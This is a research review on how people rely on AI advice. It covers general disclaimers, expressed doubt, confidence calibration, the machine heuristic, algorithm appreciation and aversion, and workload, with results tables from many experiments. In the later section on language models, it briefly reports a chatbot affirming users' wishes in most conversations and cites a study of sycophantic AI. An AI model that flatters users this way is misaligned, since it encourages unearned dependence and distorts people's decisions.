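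Telling participants to be cautious had almost no effect on how often they followed the AI's advice. When wrong advice contradicted their answer from the first session, cautioned participants switched to the AI's answer 34.3% of the time and the others 34.8%. For correct advice, the rates were 74.4% and 74.0%. These rates probably overstate the AI's influence, because people may change some answers on a second look even without advice.

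A more detailed analysis measured how well each person distinguished the two categories with and without the AI. Cautioned participants gained slightly less from right advice, and wrong advice harmed both groups about equally, so the caution had no clear benefit. Only one of the four experiments, which used shapes in the laboratory, showed the improvement Peters and Scharlau had predicted.

Performance fell while the advice was poor and returned to its earlier level when the advice improved. Seeing more errors did not make people better at rejecting them afterwards, possibly because they did not know which advice had been wrong. Peters and Scharlau did not test whether participants could recognise bad advice, whereas the speed-dating experiments showed people the model's score.

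The change in trust is less certain. Trust rose after the decline according to the abstract, but fell and did not recover according to the results section and the conclusion. The sign of the printed regression coefficient indicates a rise. A fall is more plausible, since people usually report less trust after seeing errors. If trust did fall and stay low, then trust and advice-following diverged, which would fit a review's finding that reliability changes trust faster than it changes reliance.

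### Doubt about particular answers

Stated accuracy and general cautions apply to every answer, but an AI can also express doubt about particular answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested this with 404 people, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Most saw answers attributed to a fictional "AI system A", which were real responses from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing with minor edits. The researchers chose the questions so that four of the AI's answers were right and four were wrong.

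For one group, half of the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, half began with an impersonal version, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers expressed doubt, so the doubt did not indicate which answers were wrong.

| Group | Agreed with AI's wrong answers | Agreed with AI's right answers | Confidence in AI's answers (1–5) | Intention to use the AI (1–5) |
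|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 67.0% | 88.5% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person doubt | 52.2% | 90.2% | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 59.9% | 88.7% | 3.80 | 3.36 |
| No AI | 35.3% | 77.9% | – | – |

The row for people without the AI shows how often they gave the same answers as it did. First-person doubt reduced agreement with wrong answers by about 15 percentage points and did not reduce agreement with right ones. Impersonal doubt had about half that effect, and its effects on overall agreement and accuracy were not statistically significant. Even with first-person doubt, people using the AI gave many more wrong answers to these questions than people without it.

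The effects on trust depended on how Kim and colleagues measured it. People's beliefs about the system's ability, honesty and good intentions hardly differed between the three groups, with averages from 3.86 to 4.00. But when the system expressed doubt in the first person, people had less confidence in its answers and less intention of using it. People can apparently doubt particular answers without revising their general opinion of the system.

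Random doubt reduced agreement only with wrong answers, probably because it prompted some people to check. If people had simply discounted the doubtful answers, they would also have followed right advice less often. People in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34% of doubtful answers, compared with 23% of other answers. Searching tends to confirm right answers and expose wrong ones. However, the searches were self-reported, and recorded clicks on the AI's own links did not increase.

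Checking also takes time. Participants spent 2.23 minutes on answers that expressed doubt impersonally and 1.84 minutes on answers that expressed none. They had no time limit, so someone in a hurry might benefit much less from stated doubt.

The results look less favourable when we compare doubtful answers with the other answers the same group saw. Impersonal doubt reduced agreement with wrong answers from 67% to 52%, but it also reduced agreement with right answers from 95% to 83%. With first-person doubt, agreement fell from 56% to 48% for wrong answers and from about 93% to 89% for right ones. In log-odds, impersonal doubt reduced agreement with right answers about twice as much as agreement with wrong ones. Doubt therefore lowered agreement with individual answers in general, rather than selectively with wrong ones.

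Expressing doubt was worthwhile in the experiment because half of the AI's answers were wrong. If an AI were wrong only 10% of the time and expressed doubt at random, with the same effects on agreement, impersonal doubt would prevent errors on 0.10 × 15.2 = 1.5% of the doubtful answers and cause them on 0.90 × 11.7 = 10.5%. Accuracy on those answers would fall by 9 percentage points, compared with about 2.5 for first-person doubt. Random doubt from a fairly accurate AI therefore causes more errors than it prevents, unless it leads to enough checking.

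Poelitz and colleagues tested how people respond when an AI expresses doubt only when it is wrong. In their task, a person describes pieces of a puzzle to an AI, which can see the pieces and must choose and place the right ones. In the main comparison, the person cannot see the result. The researchers showed recordings of these exchanges to 210 people and asked how they would respond to the AI's last move. With the AI's original messages, people accepted 78% of wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones. When the messages described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt only about wrong moves, people accepted 36% of wrong moves and 74% of right ones.

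This is a large reduction in overreliance with little loss in the use of right advice. However, the researchers knew which moves were wrong, and an AI in use would not have this information. The precise descriptions also account for some of the improvement. Participants said what they would do but did not have to continue the puzzle, so the study measured intentions rather than behaviour.

The wording of uncertainty also matters. *I'm Not Sure, But…* found a difference between first-person and impersonal doubt, and *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared many more phrases in a simulated trivia task. People relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 88% of those that began "I'm sure it's". The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" but 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's", which means almost the same thing. All the rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about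 25 responses per phrase, so this gap may be partly chance. Still, a developer would struggle to find a phrase that everyone takes to mean a 70% chance of being right.

### What models know and what people think they know

An AI can express useful doubt only if it has some indication of when it is wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared language models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. They measured a model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users don't normally see. Across several experiments, 301 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

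The study distinguishes between calibration and discrimination. Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. It discriminates well if right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time, compared with 59% to 60% for the participants' confidence and 50% for guessing. On multiple-choice questions, participants also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. The models' confidence contained information about their errors that their explanations did not convey.

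Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those that began "I am sure". They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, although the extra text did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A long explanation may therefore make an AI seem reliable even if it contains no information about the AI's accuracy.

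To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation from existing data, because nobody had used a system that consistently matched its wording to its confidence.

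Better information about reliability improved participants' judgement of the AI but not their own answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model. Most of them lacked the knowledge to do better than the model, even if they could now tell when it was likely to be wrong.

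The certainty an AI expresses can also affect people's confidence in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people rated this confidence from 1 to 7 after receiving AI advice. The average rating was about 5.9 when the AI expressed high certainty and 5.6 when it expressed low certainty. The AI's certainty affected people's confidence more than the correctness of its advice did. Being confident in a decision is different from following advice, but people who feel confident have less reason to check.

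*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on how finely an AI should mark its uncertainty, found that marking individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more but did not make them better at detecting its errors. A more structured format reduced how often people clicked on links and searched the web, without increasing agreement. The study suggests that people relied on the AI's uncertainty information instead of looking for outside evidence. With the medical questions, by contrast, doubt seems to have led to more searches. Perhaps a plain "I'm not sure" encourages people to look elsewhere, whereas a detailed display gives the impression that the answer has already been checked.

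### General disclaimers

Most chatbots carry a fixed notice that AI can make mistakes. In an experiment with 500 American adults, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared such a notice with fuller information about risks. Everyone read the same five health conversations, with answers from GPT-5.2. The comparison group of 116 saw only the usual notice below the conversation. The other 384 first went through a series of cards, each describing a risk with an example of a conversation that went wrong. Some sets of cards were specific to health, and some also explained how language models work.

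The cards reduced average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a scale of 1 to 5, and the health-specific ones reduced it more. Explaining how the models work had no clear additional effect. People's average confidence in deciding when to use an AI for health information was slightly lower after the cards (3.85) than before (3.97). Many participants wrote that they would now be more careful or verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how.

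The effects also depended on how much people knew about AI. In the comparison group, those who knew least about AI trusted it most and were most confident about when to use it. The cards lowered trust more among the least informed people than among the better-informed, and only the better-informed became more confident about when to rely on AI.

Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether people followed any advice, so these results provide no direct evidence about overreliance. Their trust score also mixes attitudes with intentions, since it includes agreement with statements such as "I would confidently act on the advice". The study had no group without a disclaimer, so it can't show whether the usual disclaimer has any effect.

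Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, included answers with no disclaimer in a small survey of 52 people, and found that the placement of disclaimers made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimers had influenced them. These self-reports are evidently a poor guide to actual influence here, because the average rating was 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.26 for a banner at the top.

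Some evidence on behaviour is more encouraging. In an experiment reported in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images with the help of a language model. The experiment tested a disclaimer that stayed on the screen, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. *PaperTrail* (2026), in what appears to be a summary of the same experiment, reports that a simple, persistent disclaimer can be effective. Highlighting and implied answers reduced overreliance but often slowed people down, and they did not reliably help people follow right advice and reject wrong advice.

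Participants in the Paderborn experiments read the disclaimer only at the start, and one that remains visible may work better. Peters and Scharlau suggest this explanation, citing another study in which a continuous disclaimer reduced overreliance. But the studies used different tasks, and a notice that people see every day could lose its effect after a few weeks.

### Why a confidence figure can help where a fixed warning does not

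A fixed warning applies equally to every answer, so people cannot use it to decide which ones to doubt. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, while a user working alone would get 70 right. If she follows all the advice, she gets 80 right. If a warning leads her to reject a random quarter of the advice and use her own answers instead, she gets 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 70 = 77.5 right on average. She follows less wrong advice, but she does worse overall because most of the advice she rejects is right.

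Now suppose the AI states 95% confidence in 50 of the answers and 65% in the other 50, both figures are calibrated, and her own accuracy is 70% in each half. If she follows the AI where it is 95% confident and relies on herself elsewhere, she gets 47.5 + 35 = 82.5 right on average. The figures help because they show her where she is likely to do better than the AI.

To achieve this, the AI's confidence must be calibrated and must also tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An AI that is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated if it states 80% confidence in every answer, but like the fixed warning, that figure does not distinguish between answers. If confidence does differ between right and wrong answers, a user can check only the ones most likely to be wrong.

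The gain also depends on what the user can do with the confidence figure. A user who would get only 60% of the low-confidence questions right herself should follow the AI on those too, so the figures don't help her unless she can check the answers. Poelitz and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people followed high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions did not improve because they also struggled with the cases that were difficult for the AI. The participants who read honest wording in the study by Steyvers and colleagues were in a similar position. In contrast, Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which showing the AI's numerical confidence improved people's performance.

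Numbers avoid the ambiguity of phrases such as "pretty sure", but Kim and colleagues note that people, including experts, often misinterpret numbers. No experiment described here compared a confidence figure, first-person doubt and a fixed disclaimer by giving comparable groups the same advice, so we cannot tell which works best. In theory, a figure has the advantage that it can vary from answer to answer by a known amount. Doubt expressed in words shares some of this advantage if the AI uses it selectively.

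Both depend on how well the AI can predict its own errors. In the puzzle task, a model's raw probabilities implied an average confidence of 97%, but it was right only 53% of the time. Asking the model separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one gave better calibrated figures, but they still only weakly predicted which moves were wrong. When Poelitz and colleagues used these figures to decide where the AI should express doubt, people deferred to the doubt but didn't make better decisions.

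## Experiments on the apparent objectivity of AI

When people lack information about a particular AI, such as accuracy figures or expressions of doubt, they may rely on what they believe about machines in general. People commonly believe that machines are neutral, exact, tireless and consistent. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar called this mental shortcut the machine heuristic. If people use it, merely learning that advice comes from an AI should make them more likely to follow it, even when the advice is wrong.

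An adviser can be exact without being neutral. A mortgage calculator, for example, may be perfectly exact and still favour its owner's loans. In Lee and See's terms, neutrality concerns an adviser's purpose and exactness concerns its performance, so someone who follows an AI because it seems exact is responding to its apparent competence.

Researchers usually test the heuristic by giving everyone the same advice but telling some people that it came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Any difference in how closely the two groups follow it must then come from what they infer from the label.

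### Algorithm appreciation

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports the best-known experiments of this kind. In one, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds, and guessed again. Accurate final guesses entered them in a raffle for $10. Some read that 163 was the average guess of earlier participants, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from those participants' guesses. The algorithm label raised the average weight of advice from 0.30 to 0.45, a small to medium effect of 0.42 standard deviations (d = 0.42).

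The result held for other tasks and other descriptions of the human source:

| Task | People | Human source | Weight of advice, human label | Weight of advice, algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from a photograph | 202 | Average of earlier participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Chart positions of songs | 215 | 275 participants | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 48 people | 0.26 | 0.38 |
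| Weight from a photograph | 102 | One participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Age | 671 | One participant out of 314 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

Logg and colleagues called this algorithm appreciation. On average, 119 researchers in their field wrongly predicted that people in the romantic attraction experiment would follow the human advice more.

In another experiment, 403 people chose whose estimate would determine a bonus of up to $1. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, and when it was their own, 66% did. However, they had read that the algorithm was "a sophisticated model, put together by thoughtful analysts", which is a good reason to choose it whether or not machines seem objective. Experts were less affected by whether advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm or from people. Seventy national security professionals gave little weight to either, and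 with algorithmic advice their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary online workers.

Most of the advice was good, so these results don't show overreliance. In the age task, the algorithm drew on the guesses of all 314 people, so participants would have done best to adopt its answer outright, but they moved only about a third of the way toward it. The label helped people here, but the same effect would hurt them if the advice were wrong.

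Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, tested over 1,100 online workers on a wider range of tasks. Participants marked their answer on a slider between two options, saw advice, and could then move the slider. Everyone read that the source was 80% accurate, and their bonus depended on their answers both before and after the advice.

| Task | Changed their answer, human label | Changed their answer, AI label | Expected to do better |
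|---|---|---|---|
| Period of a painting | 46.0% | 52.3% | AI |
| City in a photograph | 48.2% | 54.5% | AI |
| Income from census data | 41.8% | 47.5% | AI |
| Sarcasm in online posts | 39.8% | 34.0% | People |

These figures include people who only became surer of the answer they already had, so they are not switch rates. Among people who changed their answers, the label had no detectable effect on the size of the change.

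The AI label reduced the use of advice about sarcasm, so people evidently don't apply the machine heuristic to everything. Participants were more likely to use advice if they thought its source, AI or human, was the better one for the task, even though everyone had read the same accuracy figure. This finding is not very robust. When Vodrahalli and colleagues repeated the painting task with a stated accuracy of 65% or 95%, the estimated effect of this belief about competence was about zero at 65% and negative at 95%. In a small test, the label made no difference to 37 dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy skin lesions. They changed their answers in 29.7% of cases with AI advice and 29.8% with human advice.

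### Following an AI against one's own judgement

Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) report in *Trust and reliance on AI* that merely knowing advice came from an AI led people to follow it, even when it contradicted both the available information and their own assessment. Following the advice often left them worse off, and it also harmed others.

The experiment was an interactive game with real payoffs. The year before, *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner, 2023) set out the team's plan for a version of the trust game from behavioural economics. A player can keep a sum of money or pass all of it to a partner. If the player passes it on, the experimenters triple it, and the partner either keeps everything or returns half. In one round, the player gets advice about a new partner, based on that partner's past decisions. Some players read that the advice comes from an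 expert, others that it comes from a GPT language model. A control group gets no advice, which shows what most people would do with the same information.

Suppose a player can keep $10 or pass it to a partner. Passing it on brings back either $15 or nothing, so it pays on average if the chance of a return is above two thirds. If the partner has returned the money in nine of ten rounds, passing it on is worth about $13.50. A player who keeps the $10 because the AI advises it gives up $3.50 on average, and the partner gets nothing instead of at least $15.

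The plan uses an unusual definition of overreliance. Nobody can know in advance what a partner will do, so the plan treats following counterintuitive advice as a sign of overtrust, even if the advice turns out to be right. But a player may follow such advice without thinking that the AI is neutral. She may think it has found a pattern in the partner's history that she missed, or she may want something other than herself to blame if the decision goes badly.

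### Algorithm aversion and subjective tasks

Other experiments have found the opposite of algorithm appreciation. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term algorithm aversion after five studies in which people chose whether their pay would depend on an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. People who had seen the algorithm's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

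The two findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the earlier studies who had seen no forecasts either preferred the algorithm or were indifferent. The machine heuristic may even contribute to the aversion, because someone who expects a machine to be exact will be more disappointed by its first error. If so, the heuristic should cause the most overreliance among new users and those who never find out which advice was wrong.

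*Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) found that people trusted and used algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective. It reports four online laboratory studies with over 1,400 people and two field studies with over 56,000. In one field study, described in Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), people clicked more often on Facebook advertisements for dating advice from a human than from an algorithm, but for financial advice it made no difference. In the other, an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice attracted more clicks when it claimed that quantifiable data is the best way to choose a date. Clicking on an advertisement is very different from following advice, but the people who clicked did not know they were in an experiment, which makes their interest more believable.

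In this research, "objective" describes a task with facts to measure, not the adviser. A person might believe that an algorithm has no favourites among possible partners and still not want its dating advice. Castelo and colleagues suggest instead, in *Let the Machine Decide*, that people credit machines with logic but not with emotion or intuition, and so expect them to be bad at tasks that need either. This explanation is also about perceived competence.

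*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (July 2026) suggests that AI can also be at a disadvantage on objective tasks. In one experiment, participants corrected the boxes that a simulated system had drawn around objects in photographs. In two others, participants adjusted a simulated system's list of the words that best indicated a text's topic, which is partly a matter of opinion. Correcting boxes lowered trust in the system and estimates of its accuracy, but adjusting words did not. Participants also thought that the image system got worse over time and that the text system got better, although neither system changed. Perhaps people are more willing to use an AI when a task has a right answer, but also notice more of its mistakes. The study did not compare the AI with a human adviser, and the image and text tasks differed in more than subjectivity.

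People don't always prefer a machine, even with numbers. According to the University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024), 3,600 Americans saw forecasts for the S&P 500 share index from human analysts, an AI or both together, and were most likely to believe the human analysts. These analysts were professionals, whereas the human advice in Logg's experiments mostly came from other participants. People may well trust advice labelled as AI more than a stranger's but less than an expert's.

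It is less clear how willing people are to rely on AI for moral questions. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) reports that people accept AI less for moral evaluation, healthcare and criminal justice than for calculation and prediction. But in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people considered everyday moral dilemmas and turned down every AI adviser in only 12% of choices about whom to consult. The figure rose to 38% when the AI would act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical and offered no human alternative, so they can't show whether people would rather have asked a friend.

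Across many studies, people on average slightly prefer humans to AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average effect of d = −0.21, which varied widely by domain and by the term used for the AI. Another meta-analysis, summarised by MIT Sloan, covered more than 160 studies and found that people preferred AI where it seemed more capable than humans and the task did not call for a personal approach. Independent coders rated how capable the AI would seem in each study, so this finding too is partly an inference about what participants believed.

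### Tests with current language models

The algorithms in the older experiments gave only a number. Advice from language models comes with supporting reasons, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the source label from the effect of the text.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-5.5 with live human advisers. Participants had a chance to win £97 and decided how much of it they would give to a charity. They rated ChatGPT as much more rational (d = 0.98) and more trustworthy (d = 0.92) than the human advisers. Yet average donations did not differ significantly between participants who talked to ChatGPT (£25.80), those who talked to a person (£28.30) and those who received no advice (£30.40).

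The extra trust may still have affected behaviour. When the advisers suggested an amount, ChatGPT's average was £36.70 and the humans' was £35.90, so people could have followed ChatGPT more closely without giving a different amount on average. The trust also may not have come from the label. ChatGPT wrote 525 words per conversation, compared with 64.5 for the human advisers, and affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47%. Only 64% of those who talked to a human believed they were doing so.

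*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* avoids this problem by changing the label on the advice but not the text. In this 2026 experiment, people rated AI-written advice higher overall with an "Expert" label than with no label (d = 0.47). Ratings of advice written by experts hardly depended on the label. If anything, this suggests that attributing advice to an expert gives it more authority than attributing it to AI, though participants did not have to act on the advice.

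The University of Bayreuth (2026) reports an experiment that bears more directly on neutrality. People chose a savings plan after talking to a chatbot. Some talked to a "bank AI" and learned that the bank could profit from their choice. This did not measurably reduce the chatbot's influence. Chatbots also swayed people more than human financial advisers did, whether the advice was good or bad.

If people followed chatbots mainly because they seemed neutral, a stated conflict of interest should have weakened the effect. Perhaps the chatbot's arguments were simply persuasive, or participants overlooked the warning or thought that software would be fair whoever owned it. To decide between these explanations, researchers need to ask people how neutral they thought the chatbot was.

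### Whether the experiments measured objectivity

Few researchers have asked people whether they think AI is objective. Logg and colleagues asked 226 people to define an algorithm, and 42% described mathematics or calculation, 26% a step-by-step procedure and 14% logic or a formula. One participant wrote that an algorithm should give the same result for the same input "exactly and consistently". These answers fit a belief that algorithms are exact, but no category of answers concerned fairness or freedom from bias. Vodrahalli and colleagues asked participants who would do better at the task. Neither group measured perceived objectivity in its experiments, so it is only an interpretation of the label's effect.

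*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) searched participants' written comments for descriptions of the AI as objective, unbiased or neutral. One participant praised its "helpful guidance free from bias", and another liked that it did not immediately take the user's side. The researchers call this analysis limited because it misses participants who thought the AI was objective but didn't write it down. It also can't show that participants who described the AI this way were more likely to follow its advice.

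An AI label can suggest many things besides objectivity. Someone who reads that "an algorithm" predicted a song's chart position may assume that it had sales figures that 275 members of the public would not have. A technology may also attract attention for a while because it is new.

The evidence is strongest for perceived competence as a cause of overreliance. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people read transcripts from a game show and judged who was lying, with advice from an AI. When the AI was inaccurate and they did not know it, they did worse than they would have alone. When they learned how accurate it was, their performance recovered. This is overreliance in the strict sense, and participants' expectations of what AI can do contributed to it. An impression of neutrality was probably not the main cause, because an accuracy figure does not measure neutrality.

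### How to isolate objectivity

An experiment on neutrality has to keep the adviser's apparent competence the same across conditions. This is difficult because people expect a biased adviser to make more mistakes. One solution is to vary the direction of the mistakes but not their number.

In a hypothetical set of 100 choices between an expensive product and a cheap one, each is the better buy in 50 cases. Two advisers are both right 80 times. The neutral one wrongly recommends each product 10 times, while the biased one makes all 20 of its mistakes in favour of the expensive product.

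| Adviser | Right when recommending the expensive product | Right when recommending the cheap one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 40 of 50 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Biased | 50 of 70 (71%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |

Participants would read that their adviser is right 80% of the time and that its employer or owner earns a commission on the expensive product. They would not learn whether the commission affects the advice. Some would believe the adviser is a person and others that it is an AI, but both groups would see the same recommendations. If people think an AI is more neutral than a salesperson, they should follow the AI more than the salesperson when the expensive product is recommended, and less when the cheap one is. If the AI label mainly suggests competence, they should follow the AI more in both cases. As a check, a further group would have an adviser with no commission involved, where any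 advantage the AI gains from seeming neutral should mostly disappear.

The experiments also need to control for the other meanings of the label. Participants should know that both advisers saw the same product information, and they should make enough choices for any novelty to wear off. The researchers should ask separately how neutral and how accurate the adviser seemed, preferably of different participants, so that the questions don't prompt people to look for bias. They could also use the design of *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), which showed financial advice in the style of an AI, an expert or an online community under correct labels, wrong labels or none. With language models, that design would separate the effect of the label from the effect of the writing.

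## Experiments on workload and task complexity

Most participants in the experiments described so far had one task and no distractions. At work, people often consult an AI while doing something else, or because a task is too hard to do alone. If these conditions make people follow more advice while their trust in the AI stays the same or falls, higher trust can't be the reason. Testing this requires measuring both trust and how often people follow advice, and Patton found few experiments that report both.

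The source of the workload also matters. When the advised task gets harder, people get worse at it, so following the AI more may be sensible if the AI handles the harder task better than they do. Adding a second task leaves people just as able to do the first, but with less attention to give it.

### Accepting doubtful advice under load

Researchers often cite *The Influence of Task Load and Automation Trust on Deception Detection* (Biros, Daly and Gunsch, 2004) when they write that load increases reliance on automation. Daly's 2002 master's thesis, *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, which Biros supervised, appears to describe the same experiment.

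Forty military students and officer cadets played the part of weapons directors, who sit aboard a radar aircraft and send other planes against the enemy. The system recommended where to send each plane. Participants could accept one recommendation with a single click, or all the current ones through a menu, while directing a plane by hand took at least three clicks. Half of the participants had a high workload, with about two and a half times as many friendly and enemy forces to deal with as the other half. Half of each group read that an enemy had attacked the system and that its recommendations might be unreliable. The attack was made up, because the computers were too slow for Daly to alter the recommendations during the task.

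| Group | Recommendations accepted | Trust afterwards (1–6) |
|---|---|---|
| No warning, low load | 82% | 4.72 |
| No warning, high load | 84% | 4.90 |
| Warning, low load | 42% | 3.54 |
| Warning, high load | 62% | 3.38 |

Among participants who had read the warning, a higher load raised acceptance by 20 percentage points, while trust was, if anything, slightly lower. This is consistent with a direct effect of workload on acceptance. Among those who had not read the warning, load made almost no difference to acceptance or trust.

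Daly concluded that load moderates the effect of trust, so that distrust reduces acceptance less when people are busy. Load raised the log-odds of acceptance by 0.81 with the warning and only 0.12 without it, so the pattern isn't just a result of percentages bunching together near 100. But Daly compared the groups in pairs and did not test whether these two effects of load differed. Based on the published averages, the difference is 18 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9, which is just short of statistical significance. With ten people in each group, the evidence for moderation is weak. Even the direct effect was only just significant, in a comparison of 20 people.

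The trust questionnaire asked participants whether they had been willing to accept recommendations in risky and uncertain situations, which is close to asking whether they had accepted them. This flaw probably inflated the correlation of 0.68 between trust and acceptance. It also makes the effect of load more striking, since busy participants accepted more of the doubtful recommendations but didn't report being more willing to accept them.

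The thesis does not show whether participants overrelied on the system, because it does not report how many of the accepted recommendations were wrong. The busy participants who disregarded the warning may have done well, since the system worked as before. Accepting a recommendation also saved them from directing planes by hand, so they had a reason to accept it besides avoiding the effort of checking.

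Daly also describes an earlier simulation by Fields (2001) that is more relevant to checking. Participants could contact another source to verify suspicious information, but said afterwards that they had been too busy to do so or had forgotten that they could. These explanations are self-reported, and there was no less busy group for comparison, but such lapses could lead a busy person to follow advice without trusting it.

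### Load from a second task

Daly's participants could see recommendations throughout. In other experiments, people chose whether to turn automation on, and Patton found that task difficulty generally did not affect that choice. But the evidence was thin, because one experiment had ten participants and another varied many things at once. Patton therefore ran three experiments of her own.

In the first experiment, 155 students watched a truck fill with packages and had three seconds to dispatch it once it was full. At the same time, they matched four-letter package codes on the other half of the screen. They could switch on a truck alert, which was right 13 times out of 15. Patton increased the workload by making the codes harder to tell apart, without changing the truck task.

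The harder codes lowered performance. Students matched 81% of them correctly, compared with 93% of the easy ones, and dispatched 57% of trucks on time instead of 63%. But students were not significantly more likely to switch on the alert, with rates of 60% and 55% at the two levels of load. Neither their trust in the alert nor their self-confidence changed significantly.

The students may not have felt that they needed help. They rated their workload only slightly higher with the harder codes (3.55 out of 5, compared with 3.33) and remained about as confident that they could handle the trucks by hand. Patton cites a similar finding by Horrey and colleagues, in which drivers rated driving with a second task as no harder than driving alone, although they drove worse with it. The experiment shows that a modest extra load need not make people seek help, but a load heavy enough to lower their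 confidence might.

Students who never switched on the alert trusted it less and had more confidence in themselves than those who did, as the older theory predicts. Students who first did the task by hand later chose the alert more often than those who started with it, even though the two groups did not differ in how far self-confidence exceeded trust. Perhaps they had learned how useful the alert was by working without it.

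Patton's main measure can't show overreliance, because it recorded whether students chose to use the alert, not whether they obeyed it. A student could switch the alert on and still look at the truck before dispatching, in which case a false alarm would do no harm.

The other experiments that Patton summarises had mixed results. People looked less at the automated task under load in both Zhang and Yang's experiment (2017), where trust stayed the same, and that of Karpinsky and colleagues (2018), where it fell. Zhang and Yang also found that load did not affect how often people went along with the automation. Chien and colleagues (2019) found that under a higher load, people trusted the automation more and acted on its alerts more often, but were less willing to take its silence to mean that all was well. Only the result for alerts fits the idea that load makes people follow automation by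 raising their trust.

Zhang and Yang's result shows that people can check automation less without agreeing with it more often. Checking less could still have led participants to miss more of its errors, since overall agreement can stay the same when this happens.

### When the advised task gets harder

Patton's second and third experiments varied the difficulty of the task the automation helped with. In the second, 50 online participants steered a ship among 5, 10, 15 or 20 others and tried to find the one that was chasing them or copying their movements. They could switch on an aid that highlighted suspicious ships.

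People used the aid in 52% of trials with 5 ships and 63% of trials with 20. The test across all four levels found no significant difference, and only a follow-up comparison of the two extremes found one (p = 0.03). Picking out the largest gap after a non-significant overall test makes a false positive more likely, so this is weak evidence that difficulty matters.

The aid became less accurate as the task got harder. By the end of a trial, it was highlighting the hostile ship 89% of the time with 5 ships, but only 62% of the time with 20. People used it slightly more when it was less accurate. Using it was still sensible, because participants identified the ship and its behaviour correctly in 43% of trials with the aid and 26% without it. Some people never switched it on even though they were doing badly, and those who did worst alone were no more likely to use it than anyone else.

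Patton measured trust and self-confidence only at the end of that experiment, so its results can't show whether either changed with difficulty. The third experiment measured both at each difficulty level, using the same task with 2, 15 or 28 ships. The analysis covered 86 people. One group had 15 ships after practising with 2, and the other after practising with 28, so the table gives two averages each for trust and self-confidence with 15 ships.

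| Number of ships | Correct answers | Perceived difficulty (1–5) | Trust | Self-confidence | Aid switched on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 2.37 | 3.20 | 3.31 | 45% |
| 15 | 56% | 4.06 | 3.21 and 3.34 | 2.43 and 2.31 | 78% |
| 28 | 49% | 4.29 | 3.49 | 2.17 | 83% |

When the number of ships increased from 2 to 15, use of the aid rose by 33 percentage points while trust stayed the same. From 15 to 28 ships, trust rose slightly but significantly, from 3.34 to 3.49, and use did not change significantly. Higher trust therefore can't explain the large increase in use. Lower self-confidence is a more plausible explanation, since it fell by almost a point between 2 and 15 ships.

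Patton's full regression included the number of ships, perceived workload, perceived difficulty, self-confidence and trust, but only the number of ships and self-confidence predicted use of the aid. It therefore does not support the abstract's claim that perceived workload influenced use. The averages do seem to support that claim, because people used the aid more at the levels they found harder.

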